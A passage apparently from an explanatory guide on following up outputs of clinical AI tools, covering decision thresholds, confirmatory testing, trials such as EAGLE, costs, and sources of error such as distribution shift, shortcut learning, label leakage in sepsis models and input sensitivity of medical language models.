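Now add a test. It can change the decision only if a positive result would lift the patient above the treatment threshold and a negative result would drop the patient below it. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so dividing $H/B$ by those ratios gives the two limits:

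$$\text{testing threshold (odds)} = \frac{H/B}{LR_{+}} \qquad \text{test-treatment threshold (odds)} = \frac{H/B}{LR_{-}}$$

This example uses invented values for the treatment and the test. The benefit of treating someone with HCM is four times the harm of treating someone without it, so the treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The confirmatory test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which gives likelihood ratios of 18 and about 0.105. The testing threshold is then 1.4% and the test-treatment threshold 70%.

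An ordinary patient starts with a probability of 0.2%, well below the testing zone's lower limit of 1.4%, so nobody should scan the whole population. The flag raises the probability to 13.7%, which is inside the testing zone. If the test is positive, the probability rises to 74% and the doctor treats the patient. If it is negative, the probability falls to 1.6% and the doctor does not. Mount Sinai's example of a calibrated score, a 60% chance, would also fall in the testing zone.

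The calculation so far assumes the test has no cost or risk. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, point out that a test with a real cost or risk may not be worth doing for a patient just above the testing threshold. If the burden of the test in the example is a tenth of the harm of needless treatment, the zone shrinks to between 4.1% and 63%.

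Clinicians rarely do this calculation, and their instincts can be far from its results. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated treatment thresholds of around 2% to 3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One likely reason is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. Two clinicians who agree on what a flag means may therefore still disagree about what to do next, and instructions that give only a probability won't resolve that disagreement.

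The formula also has to change for tools that predict an event, such as a blood clot, instead of detecting a disease the patient already has. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the classic model can count such an event twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit of preventing it. They propose treating when the risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug causes a serious complication in 2% of patients and halves the risk of an equally serious clot, a clinician would treat patients whose clot risk is above 4%. No test can confirm an event that hasn't happened yet, so a clinician can only check whether the risk estimate suits the patient.

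### The next step for four types of tool

The workflow in the FDA summary for a Viz HCM flag begins with the patient's existing records, which is sensible because the records alone could have explained two in five of the flags at Cleveland Clinic. If the records don't explain the flag, the clinician takes a cardiac and family history, examines the patient and arranges imaging. The usual first choice is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows how thick the heart muscle is and how well it pumps.

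A positive output from a skin-lesion tool leads to a referral, and then to a biopsy if the dermatologist thinks the lesion needs one. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* extends the threshold model from single tests to the whole diagnostic process. On that view, a referral has its own threshold. If a doctor refers any lesion with more than a 5% chance of being high-risk, then for an average lesion from DermaSensor's main study, only a "Monitor" output, which puts that chance at 3.4%, would change the decision.

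Most of these referrals will end in reassurance. In the study by Tepedino and colleagues, the three dermatologists on the panel thought that only 38.5% of the lesions with a positive output needed further action.

Autonomous screening tools check retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) without a clinician reading the images. After a positive output, an eye specialist should therefore examine the eye itself, normally through a dilated pupil, and decide on treatment.

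Ungradable images need their own instruction, because staff may treat them as negative results. Staff should retake the photograph, using drops to widen the pupil if necessary, and refer the patient for an eye examination if that fails. Cataracts and small pupils spoil photographs and are common among older people with diabetes, so patients with ungradable images may well have more eye disease than average. Suppose a tool catches 90% of disease on gradable images, but one diseased patient in ten has an ungradable one. If the clinic sends those patients home, it catches only 81% of all disease.

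Sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection, fits the confirmatory-test model least well. Blood cultures take a day or more to grow and can stay negative in a patient who has sepsis. Its onset is hard to establish even in hindsight. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, cite a study in which reviewers of the same records agreed on when sepsis had begun in only 36% of cases.

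A clinician who gets a sepsis alert should go to the patient at once and decide on each action separately, because the actions differ in their balance of harm and benefit. Blood cultures and a lactate measurement do little harm, so even a modest suspicion of sepsis justifies them. Giving antibiotics requires a stronger suspicion if the patient is stable, but very little if the patient is deteriorating. A large volume of intravenous fluid can injure someone with a weak heart or lungs, however likely sepsis is.

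The treatment threshold for tuberculosis can vary widely with the patient's condition. In a study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, clinicians made treatment decisions for hypothetical patients with HIV. Their choices implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for a stable inpatient with possible tuberculosis and 3.4% for an unstable one. For the unstable patient, the test-treatment threshold was 23%, so above that probability the clinicians should have treated without waiting for even a rapid molecular test.

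Hospitals can have someone review an alert before treatment starts. In the Sepsis Watch system, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, a rapid-response nurse reviews the model's output and escalates where necessary. After its introduction, patients received antibiotics sooner, but this is an association and doesn't show how many of them needed antibiotics. A team that treats before confirming the diagnosis must also reassess the patient, and should stop the antibiotics if another explanation emerges.

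### What makes confirmation independent

In the worked example, a positive confirmatory test multiplied the odds by 18. That figure applies only if the test is as accurate in flagged patients as in other patients. It may be less accurate in flagged patients if it relies on the same inputs as the model or tends to give wrong results for the same patients.

A second reading of the same ECG uses the same input as the algorithm. An echocardiogram uses ultrasound instead, but it can still share a source of error. High blood pressure, a likely cause of false flags, also produces a thick heart wall on the scan, so a clinician who treats a thick wall as confirmation of HCM may repeat the algorithm's mistake. The scan confirms HCM only if the clinician also considers whether high blood pressure or a narrowed aortic valve would explain the thickening. Similarly, a blurred retinal photograph limits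 a specialist who rereads it, but not one who examines the eye. A biopsy is more independent of DermaSensor than a dermatologist's visual examination of the lesion, because the pathologist sees the cells.

The judgment of people who have seen the flag is only partly independent of it. Suppose a cardiologist reading scans correctly identifies 90% of patients with HCM and wrongly diagnoses 10% of those without it, for a likelihood ratio of 9. If the cardiologist knows about the flag and goes along with it in 30% of cases, the true positive rate rises to 93% and the false positive rate to 37%, so the ratio drops to 2.5. For a patient with a 13.7% probability of HCM before the reading, a positive result would then raise the probability to about 28%, compared with 59% if the reading were independent. These numbers are invented, but even occasional deference makes a positive reading much less informative,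 because it adds far more false positives than true ones.

Researchers deal with this by blinding. Tepedino and colleagues, for example, hid the device's output from the dermatologists on their panel. A clinic can't usually keep a referral's origin secret, but the reader can record an interpretation of the scan or lesion before opening the AI result. The referral letter can also state the clinical question ("unexplained thickening?") without the score.

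### Trials of flags in routine care

The best-known trial of AI-prompted follow-up is EAGLE, which Yao and colleagues reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). Ejection fraction is the percentage of blood in the left ventricle that is pumped out with each beat. A low ejection fraction is treatable but often goes unnoticed. The researchers randomised 120 primary care teams, whose 22,641 patients had no known heart failure and were having an ECG anyway. The algorithm analysed every ECG, but only clinicians in the intervention group saw its output.

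According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive output triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and clinicians got further emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining. Even so, only about half of the flagged patients had the scan.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial among 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. The researchers randomised patients by medical record number, and doctors in the intervention group saw on-screen alerts about high-risk ECGs. Both trials counted new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less, within 90 days in EAGLE and within 30 days in Taiwan.

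| | EAGLE, output shown | EAGLE, usual care | Taiwan, output shown | Taiwan, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,573 | 11,068 | 6,840 | 6,791 |
| New diagnoses, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Patients flagged | 692 | 664 | 629 | 583 |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| New diagnoses, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |

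In both trials, the output led to roughly four or five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, though by different routes. In EAGLE, clinicians scanned more of the flagged patients. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 78 of the 343 scans in flagged patients (22.7%) showed an ejection fraction of 40% or less, a stricter cut-off. The share in the usual-care group was almost the same, so the extra scans were about as likely to find a low ejection fraction as those that doctors would have ordered unprompted.

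In Taiwan, doctors who saw the alert did not scan more patients, but 79 of their 231 scans in flagged patients (34.2%) found a low ejection fraction, compared with 50 of 248 (20.2%) under usual care. Every flagged patient got the same label, so the label alone could not have helped doctors choose which of them to scan. Tsai and colleagues suggest cardiology consultations as an explanation. These were more common in the alert group (29.3% compared with 23.5%), but the researchers examined them only after seeing the data. People reading the scans may also have known about the alert and measured borderline ejection fractions as low. This is probably not the main explanation, because it would mostly have added values just under 50%, and the increase was concentrated between 31% and 40%.

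False positives were common in both trials. Two-thirds of the patients whom the Taiwanese doctors scanned after an alert had a normal result. In EAGLE, about 61% did, assuming every new diagnosis came from a scan. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives EAGLE's positive predictive value among scanned patients as about 19.5%, but that figure divides by all flagged patients, including the half who were never scanned. The correct figure is around 39%.

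Ahmed and colleagues combined these two trials with a Nigerian one in pregnant and recently pregnant women. They found that screening raised new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but low in the table. The low rating is easier to defend, because clinicians knew which group they were in and the protocol gave every woman in the Nigerian intervention group an echocardiogram, regardless of the AI output. An updated search in September 2026 found no further eligible trials, though two were still running.

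They also conclude that AI directs scans towards the right patients without adding many. In EAGLE, the overall increase was small mostly because only 6% of patients were flagged, so even a large rise in scanning among them hardly changed the total. Clinicians scanned unflagged patients about equally often in both groups (17.3% and 17.0%), so the alerts added scans without visibly replacing any.

A trial in six English primary care clinics suggests that a flag has no effect if nobody follows it up. The trial used a model to identify people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and invited them for testing. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that 5.63% of the high-risk group received a diagnosis of this or a related rhythm disorder, compared with 4.93% under usual care, which is no clear difference. The figure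 was 9.41% among those who took the test, but this is weaker evidence because people who turn up for a test may differ from those who don't.

For HCM there is an implementation study but no comparison group. EMJ's *AI-Enabled ECG Helps Identify Undiagnosed Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports on the use of Viz HCM in five US health systems in 2023. The tool flagged about 3% of nearly 146,000 ECGs, and clinicians reviewed just under 70% of the flags. The researchers enrolled 217 eligible patients for follow-up, of whom 17 turned out to have HCM. That is 8% of those enrolled but only about one new diagnosis for every 180 flags that a clinician reviewed. (Some patients outside the study may have received a diagnosis later.)

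It is not known whether any of this helps patients. In the Taiwan trial, 30-day mortality was about the same in both groups, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither that trial nor EAGLE was designed to show such benefits. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of ECG screening, concludes that hospitals should not adopt it widely without evidence that patients benefit. That seems too strict for a tool that only prompts a harmless scan for a treatable condition, but the lack of evidence is a good reason not to promise patients that they will live longer.

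### The costs of confirmation

Thao and colleagues put the price of an echocardiogram at $1,801. At that price, scans of flagged patients in EAGLE cost about $7,900 for each patient found to have an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The yield is lower for HCM. Scanning all 754 of Cleveland Clinic's flagged patients without an earlier diagnosis would cost about $21,600 for each of the 63 found to have HCM.

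Thao and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the low-ejection-fraction program is good value, at $27,858 per year of healthy life gained, but the estimate rests partly on an assumption that favors the program. They assume that flagged patients who were never scanned had a 33.8% chance of a low ejection fraction. The rate among flagged patients who were scanned was only 22.7%, and doctors presumably scanned the more worrying cases. The usual-care group had more unscanned patients, so the assumption makes usual care look worse.

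The model also leaves out incidental findings and patients' worry, which are harder to price. It assumes that the scans produced no incidental findings that affected the comparison, but an echocardiogram can reveal a leaking valve that needs care, or a minor abnormality that leads only to more appointments. Most patients with an HCM flag don't have the disease, but until the scan they know only that they have been flagged for a possible inherited heart condition, which could also affect their relatives. Clinicians can limit this worry by telling patients the odds as counts of people and giving them a date for the scan.

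Delay matters more for some conditions than others. In the five-system study, the median time from the ECG to imaging that suggested HCM was just over seven days. That is tolerable for a disease that usually develops over years, but it would be far too long for sepsis.

Where scans are scarce, hospitals can raise the operating threshold or choose among flagged patients. The researchers in the five-system study raised theirs and nearly halved the share of ECGs flagged. EMJ presents this as a gain in efficiency, because reviewed flags led to enrolment at least as often as before. But unless that rate rose substantially, the number of eligible patients the tool found also fell by nearly half. It is better to choose among flagged patients, scanning first those whose calibrated probability, symptoms or family history put them highest in the testing zone.

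### After a negative confirmatory test

A negative test lowers the probability of disease by an amount that depends on the patient's probability beforehand. With the invented test from the worked example, an ordinary flagged patient's probability falls to 1.6%, and most doctors would stop testing. A patient who started at a calibrated 60% falls only to about 14%, which was the ordinary patient's probability before the scan, and so needs a further test, such as an MRI of the heart.

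The clinician should also ask what else could have caused the flag. All of Cleveland Clinic's false-positive patients had another diagnosis. A clinician who only writes "HCM excluded" may therefore miss a condition that needs care, such as high blood pressure or aortic stenosis.

Some false positives may be early warnings. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), patients with normal ventricular function and a positive AI output later developed ventricular dysfunction at about four times the rate of those with a negative output (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). The algorithm may detect electrical changes that come before the heart weakens. It may also pick up age, high blood pressure and other risk factors that the doctor already knows about, in which case a positive output adds less information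 than the hazard ratio suggests.

Four times a small risk can still be small. If 1% of patients with a negative output develop the condition over some period, roughly 4% of those with a positive output will. The result justifies treating known risk factors and ordering another scan more readily if symptoms appear. It doesn't justify heart failure drugs for someone with a normal scan, or establish how often to repeat the scan. It also applies only to ventricular dysfunction, so nobody should assume that a false positive for HCM or skin cancer means a similar increase in later risk.

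The same patient will probably be flagged again at the next ECG, since whatever set off the algorithm is likely still there. A repeat flag therefore adds little new evidence. Next to the flag, the record should show the date and result of the confirmatory test, the cause of the flag if anyone found one, and what change would justify testing again.

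## Inputs and conditions that make a model less accurate

A tool's published accuracy applies to inputs and patients like those in its tests. A poor recording, an unusual patient or a change in hospital practice can make the tool less accurate, and its output will usually look the same. Clinicians who know what to look for can spot some of these problems, such as a swapped electrode or a lesion on the sole of the foot. Others can't be detected from any single case, and a warning in the instructions does little to help.

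### Faulty or missing input

An ECG tool's output can change because of differences that people can't see. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk* (Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial ECG machine that estimates, on a four-level scale, whether a patient with a normal rhythm has intermittent atrial fibrillation. Rerunning the program on stored recordings gave the same results, but two ECGs taken from the same patient within four minutes gave the same level in only 73 of 149 patients (49%). The level differed by one in 69 patients and by two in the other 7. The standard ECG measurements did not explain the changes. A one-level difference between two visits is therefore weak evidence that a patient's risk has changed.

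The researchers also deliberately moved the electrodes in 30 people. The estimate changed by two or more levels in 7 people after the chest electrodes were moved down one rib space, and in 5 after they were moved up. It also changed by that much in 4 of the 30 when the recording was repeated about 15 minutes later with every electrode in its proper place. Hamada and colleagues conclude that placement affects the result, which is plausible, but the experiment is too small to separate misplacement from ordinary variation. Deep breathing, a clenched fist and nearby electrical equipment, which all add noise to the tracing, made no clear difference.

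Other models also tolerate moderate noise. The heartbeat classifier in *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) kept its accuracy until the noise exceeded about a sixteenth of the signal's power. Losing whole leads reduces accuracy more. *HeartBeatAI* (2026) simulated this by blanking out up to three leads at random. A baseline model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) fell by over 35%, compared with 14% for a model designed to cope with missing leads.

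Swapped electrodes are uncommon but easy to miss. Ramadurai, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, found them in 15 of 1,000 ECGs at a hospital in Chennai (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.5%). The ECG machine's automated reading recognised none of the 15. A trained person can spot the signs:

- All the waves in lead III are upside down if someone has swapped the left arm and left leg electrodes.
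- All the waves in lead I are upside down if the two arm electrodes are the wrong way round.
- A limb lead shows a flat line.
- The tall upward wave does not grow steadily across the chest leads, as it normally would.

The 1.5% includes only ECGs with visible signs like these, so it probably leaves out many whose chest electrodes were just one rib space too high. Users of an ECG tool should look at the tracing before the output. If they see one of the signs, they should repeat the ECG and disregard the first result.

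The FDA test of Viz HCM excluded ECGs with a pacemaker or a corrupt lead, so the tool's accuracy figures come from recordings without these problems. The tool is not intended for patients with implanted pacemakers, and the absence of a flag in such a patient does not count as a negative output. The effect of hardware is harder to judge, because the FDA lists the make and model of the ECG machine among its subgroup analyses but its summary gives no results for them.

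Missing values can reduce a model's accuracy as much as wrong ones. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients every 15 minutes in hundreds of US hospitals. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, found that scores from the first hour of a visit vary too much if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, and recommended leaving them out. At the four health systems in the study, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it in that window, before they had a reliable score. A low score during that hour may reassure a nurse. The software already has the arrival time and laboratory results, so it could withhold the score until the blood count arrives.

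### Patients unlike those in the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the patients, equipment or practice where a model is used and those in its training data. It matters because fitting a model reduces the total error over all training cases. A group with few cases adds little to that total, so the model can fit the data well and still be badly wrong about that group.

DermaSensor's training data contained very few patients with dark skin. The FDA summary that Innolitics reprints classifies skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (always burns) to type VI (never burns). Of the 1,067 training records, 8 were type V, 3 were type VI, and 367 had no recorded type. The company used a second, more balanced set for tuning, in which 70 of 438 records were type V or VI.

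In the main study, the device caught 32 of 36 melanomas and severely atypical moles in skin types I to III, and 10 of 12 in types IV to VI. With only 12 lesions, the true sensitivity in types IV to VI could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Primary care doctors had caught 8 of the same 12. The FDA calls this suggestive of a margin of safety, but a difference of two lesions is weak evidence for one.

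The overall sensitivity of 95.5% averages over cancer types as well as skin types. The device caught 172 of 176 basal and squamous cell cancers but only 24 of 29 melanomas (82.8%, 95% confidence interval 64.2% to 94.2%), and melanoma is the most dangerous of the three. Results also varied with age. Among patients in their fifties, 24% of low-risk lesions got the negative output, "Monitor", compared with about 12% among patients aged 70 to 89. The other 88% or so of low-risk lesions in the older group got "Investigate Further".

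The summary also lists lesions on which nobody has tested the device. They include:

- lesions on the palms, soles, ears, genitals or mucosal surfaces, under the nails, or within 1 cm of the eye
- lesions on scars, tattoos, sunburned skin or hairy areas
- lesions that a doctor has already biopsied, and recurrent or metastatic ones.

The first group matters most for patients with dark skin, whose melanomas often appear on the palms, the soles or under the nails. A doctor can see all of these conditions before scanning, so the instructions can be short. If a lesion is excluded, the doctor should not scan it and should decide on clinical grounds. For a suspicious pigmented lesion in skin types IV to VI, the FDA says to base referral primarily on clinical concern, so a doctor who would otherwise refer the patient should still do so after a "Monitor" result.

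Viz HCM's subgroup results are harder to act on. The FDA's summary gives these figures, where AUC is the area under the curve:

| Group | HCM cases flagged | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's Hospital | 82 of 111 | 73.9% (65.0% to 81.2%) | 0.982 |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 75 of 107 | 70.1% (60.8% to 78.0%) | 0.986 |
| Salem Hospital | 42 of 73 | 57.5% (46.1% to 68.2%) | 0.948 |
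| Women | 85 of 139 | 61.2% (52.8% to 68.9%) | 0.979 |
| Men | 114 of 152 | 75.0% (67.5% to 81.2%) | 0.971 |
| Under 40 | 32 of 38 | 84.2% (69.2% to 92.9%) | 0.977 |
| 40 to 65 | 84 of 131 | 64.1% (55.6% to 71.8%) | 0.973 |
| Over 65 | 83 of 122 | 68.0% (59.3% to 75.7%) | 0.973 |
| Black patients | 20 of 31 | 64.5% (46.9% to 79.0%) | 0.981 |
| White patients | 149 of 223 | 66.8% (60.4% to 72.7%) | 0.972 |

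The gap in sensitivity between women and men is probably real. If the tool were equally sensitive in both, a gap this large would appear in about one study in a hundred. The FDA lists seven subgroup analyses, however, so the chance that at least one would show a difference this striking by luck is nearer 7%. Judging by the AUC, the tool separates people with HCM from people without it at least as well among women as among men. It also raised fewer false alarms in women (7 among 1,501) than in men (18 among 1,404). Together, these results suggest that women tend to get lower scores, whether or not they have HCM, and that a single threshold therefore misses a larger share of their cases.

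The same output therefore means different things for women and men. If prevalence is 0.2% in both, these counts give a positive predictive value of about 21% for women and 10% for men, though the figures are rough because there were so few false alarms. A negative output is less reassuring for a woman. The manufacturer could narrow the gap by lowering the threshold for women, but this would produce more false alarms.

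*Real-World Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiographic Analysis to Diagnose Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (Desai et al., 2025), the published version of the Cleveland Clinic study, reports similar performance in men and women. This is weak evidence against a difference between the sexes, because the study looked for new cases only among patients the tool had flagged.

Differences between the hospitals are less clear. Sensitivities this far apart across all three would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Comparing only the best and worst hospitals gives 2%, but choosing the extremes after seeing the results overstates the difference. The AUC is stronger evidence, because Salem's confidence interval (0.915 to 0.970) lies entirely below those of the other two hospitals. The tool therefore probably separated patients less well at Salem. Changing the threshold would not fully correct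 this, and the summary does not establish whether the patients, the ECG machines or something else caused it.

The age differences could also be due to chance (about 6% again), though Desai and colleagues found higher sensitivity in younger patients too. For Black patients, the interval is wide enough to include both a serious shortfall and an advantage. The manufacturer's website lists a larger study of 1,463 patients, *Racial and Phenotypic Variations in Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (Martinez and colleagues, 2024), with a sensitivity of 72.5% in African American patients and 66.8% in Caucasian patients. These results give no reason to expect more missed cases among Black patients.

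### Shortcuts

A model can do well in testing and fail elsewhere if it has learned a shortcut, meaning it uses a feature with no medical connection to the disease. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Networks could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly, and that alone was a good predictor of the label. The pneumonia detector did worse on images from a third system. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 detectors relied on text markers and the edges of the image.

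Skin images have a similar problem. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around suspicious lesions, so ink can appear more often with melanoma than with benign lesions in the training images. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial network on the same lesions with and without surgical ink. The ink reduced the network's specificity from 84% to 46%.

*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites further examples, including models that use a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. The drain is a treatment for that condition, so a model that depends on it will recognise patients doctors have already treated and may miss those who still need treatment.

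Newer models still take shortcuts, though perhaps different ones. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested models on normal chest X-rays edited to add a single abnormality. Every model also raised its estimates for unrelated abnormalities to some extent. Ark+, a large general-purpose model, was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its estimates for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. This is probably because sick patients in the training data often have several abnormalities at once. Some of the increases may have been correct, because the editing sometimes added more than the researchers intended. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to add only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to add each of the other findings.

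Cooke and colleagues mostly removed the effect by training a model on real and edited images together, which also improved its accuracy on outside data for five of six findings. However, each edited image had gained only one abnormality, and the retrained model overcorrected, tending to underestimate a second abnormality when one was already present.

A model may detect an irrelevant feature without basing its diagnoses on it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a component of an image model that focused on text in the corner of 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they erased the text, the component's attention to the lungs rose by half in those images. Yet when they disabled this component and two similar ones in a diagnostic version of the model, diagnoses changed no more often for the affected X-rays than for the rest.

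Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other components carry the same information, and that ordinary testing therefore can't reveal the shortcut. It is at least as likely that the diagnoses didn't depend much on the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi first found the component in a model trained on everyday photographs, which had never learned to link X-ray labels with disease, so the component may just respond to high contrast.

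*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, also distinguishes between the information a model can detect and the information it relies on. In a pathology example, researchers removed most of the information about the source hospital from a model's representation of tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the model's disease predictions had depended little on the hospital information. To test for this kind of reliance, the review recommends changing the suspect feature while keeping the medical content the same, and checking whether the prediction changes.

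A clinician can't run that test on a patient, and the heat maps that some tools display are a poor substitute. *Mask of Truth* (2025) hid parts of medical images from models and found strong signs that they used shortcuts on chest X-rays. For glaucoma, the accuracy figures showed no such signs, and a heat map could point to the right part of the eye while the model used the wrong feature there. Users can avoid supplying known cues, for example by photographing a lesion before marking it. They can also be wary of an output that a drain, ruler or pen mark in the picture could explain. Finding unknown shortcuts is a job for the manufacturer and for hospitals that test the tool on their own images.

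### Inputs that record clinicians' own suspicion

Sepsis models use data from the health record, which includes what doctors have already done. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate measurement or antibiotics. If the model uses those orders, it can "predict" sepsis by detecting that a doctor already suspects it, a problem known as label leakage. Its measured accuracy will be high, but its alerts will add little to what the doctor already knows.

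The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked its scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
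|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, so the model was no use for spotting sepsis before doctors did, though part of the drop may have occurred because the record contains less information of every kind early in a stay. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had placed an order before the patient met the criteria, so most of the model's apparent success came too late to help. An earlier check at Michigan had a similar result. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

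Version 2 is much better than version 1. Wong and colleagues compared its scores with the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and found an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90 at the four health systems, higher than version 1's at each. The improvement can't come from removing all inputs that reflect clinicians' behaviour, because *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists medication administration and procedures among version 2's inputs.

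Its accuracy also depends on the hospital. The University of Michigan would need a threshold score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare would need 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model handles infections that begin outside the hospital better than those that begin during a stay, and that it does worse at referral centres with complicated patients. All four hospital systems had adjusted the model to their own data before launch, so these results don't show how accurate it would be without that adjustment.

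*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's models were less accurate in outside studies than in the company's own, and that their accuracy varied a lot between sites. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health-care journalist, that most of those studies tested first-generation models. That is a fair reply about accuracy, but version 2's thresholds still differ widely between hospitals.

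Clinicians can often recognise this problem if the instructions list the inputs. An alert that appears after they have ordered cultures and antibiotics partly reflects those orders, so they should not count it as a second opinion. They should be even more cautious about a low score in a patient whom nobody has examined for infection, because the lack of orders may be part of the reason it is low.

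### Changes over time

A model can become less accurate after launch even if its software doesn't change. The COVID-19 pandemic was an abrupt example. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients who triggered an alert more than doubled after the disease arrived. Severe COVID-19 produces many of the same vital signs and laboratory results as bacterial sepsis. The alerts may still have been correct, since a virus can also cause sepsis, but they were a poorer reason to give antibiotics.

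Changes in equipment and coding are less dramatic. A new ECG machine with different filters alters every recording from the day the hospital installs it. A stricter coding rule for HCM would make a tool's positive predictive value appear to fall even if the patients and software stayed the same. The value can also appear to rise if coders start to include borderline cases.

Successful treatment can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 patients a month score above a sepsis tool's threshold, and 30 of them would develop sepsis under ordinary care. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of those cases. Only 15 patients now develop sepsis, so the tool's measured positive predictive value falls from 30% to 15%, even though it flags the same patients. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will underestimate these patients' risk under ordinary care.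 Effective treatment made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data in the same way.

Alerts can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. In validating version 2, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the record showed organ dysfunction, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics, and so help create the label it predicts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the launch and that all four systems had already been using version 1 alerts. The bias in their study was therefore probably small, but it could be larger in a hospital that introduces sepsis alerts for the first time.

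On a ward, the most visible sign of a change in the model's inputs or conditions is a sudden rise or fall in the number of alerts. Staff should report it with the date, so that whoever runs the tool can compare it with equipment changes and software updates (which staff should have been told about). Staff can't be expected to notice a slow decline in accuracy.

### How a question reaches a language model

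With a language model, the clinician usually writes the input, so its wording, gaps and irrelevant details can all cause errors. The attacks by Pan and colleagues, described earlier, showed how much deliberate changes to the input can alter a model's output. Smaller, ordinary changes also affect it.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered patients' messages in ways that had no medical significance, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces and more dramatic language. These changes made the four models tested about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. *Medical Large Language Models are Easily Distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant sentences to exam questions, for example about another person's illness, and accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. Newer models have since replaced most of those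 in both studies, so the results show what types of error can occur but not how often they occur now.

Even a perfect model can't use facts that are left out of the question. If the question doesn't mention that the patient takes a blood thinner, the answer will suit someone who doesn't take one. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Given the full description of a case, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who described the same case to the models in their own words identified one less than 34.5% of the time, partly because they left out important details. Clinicians would presumably do better, but they also write in a hurry and may omit details too.

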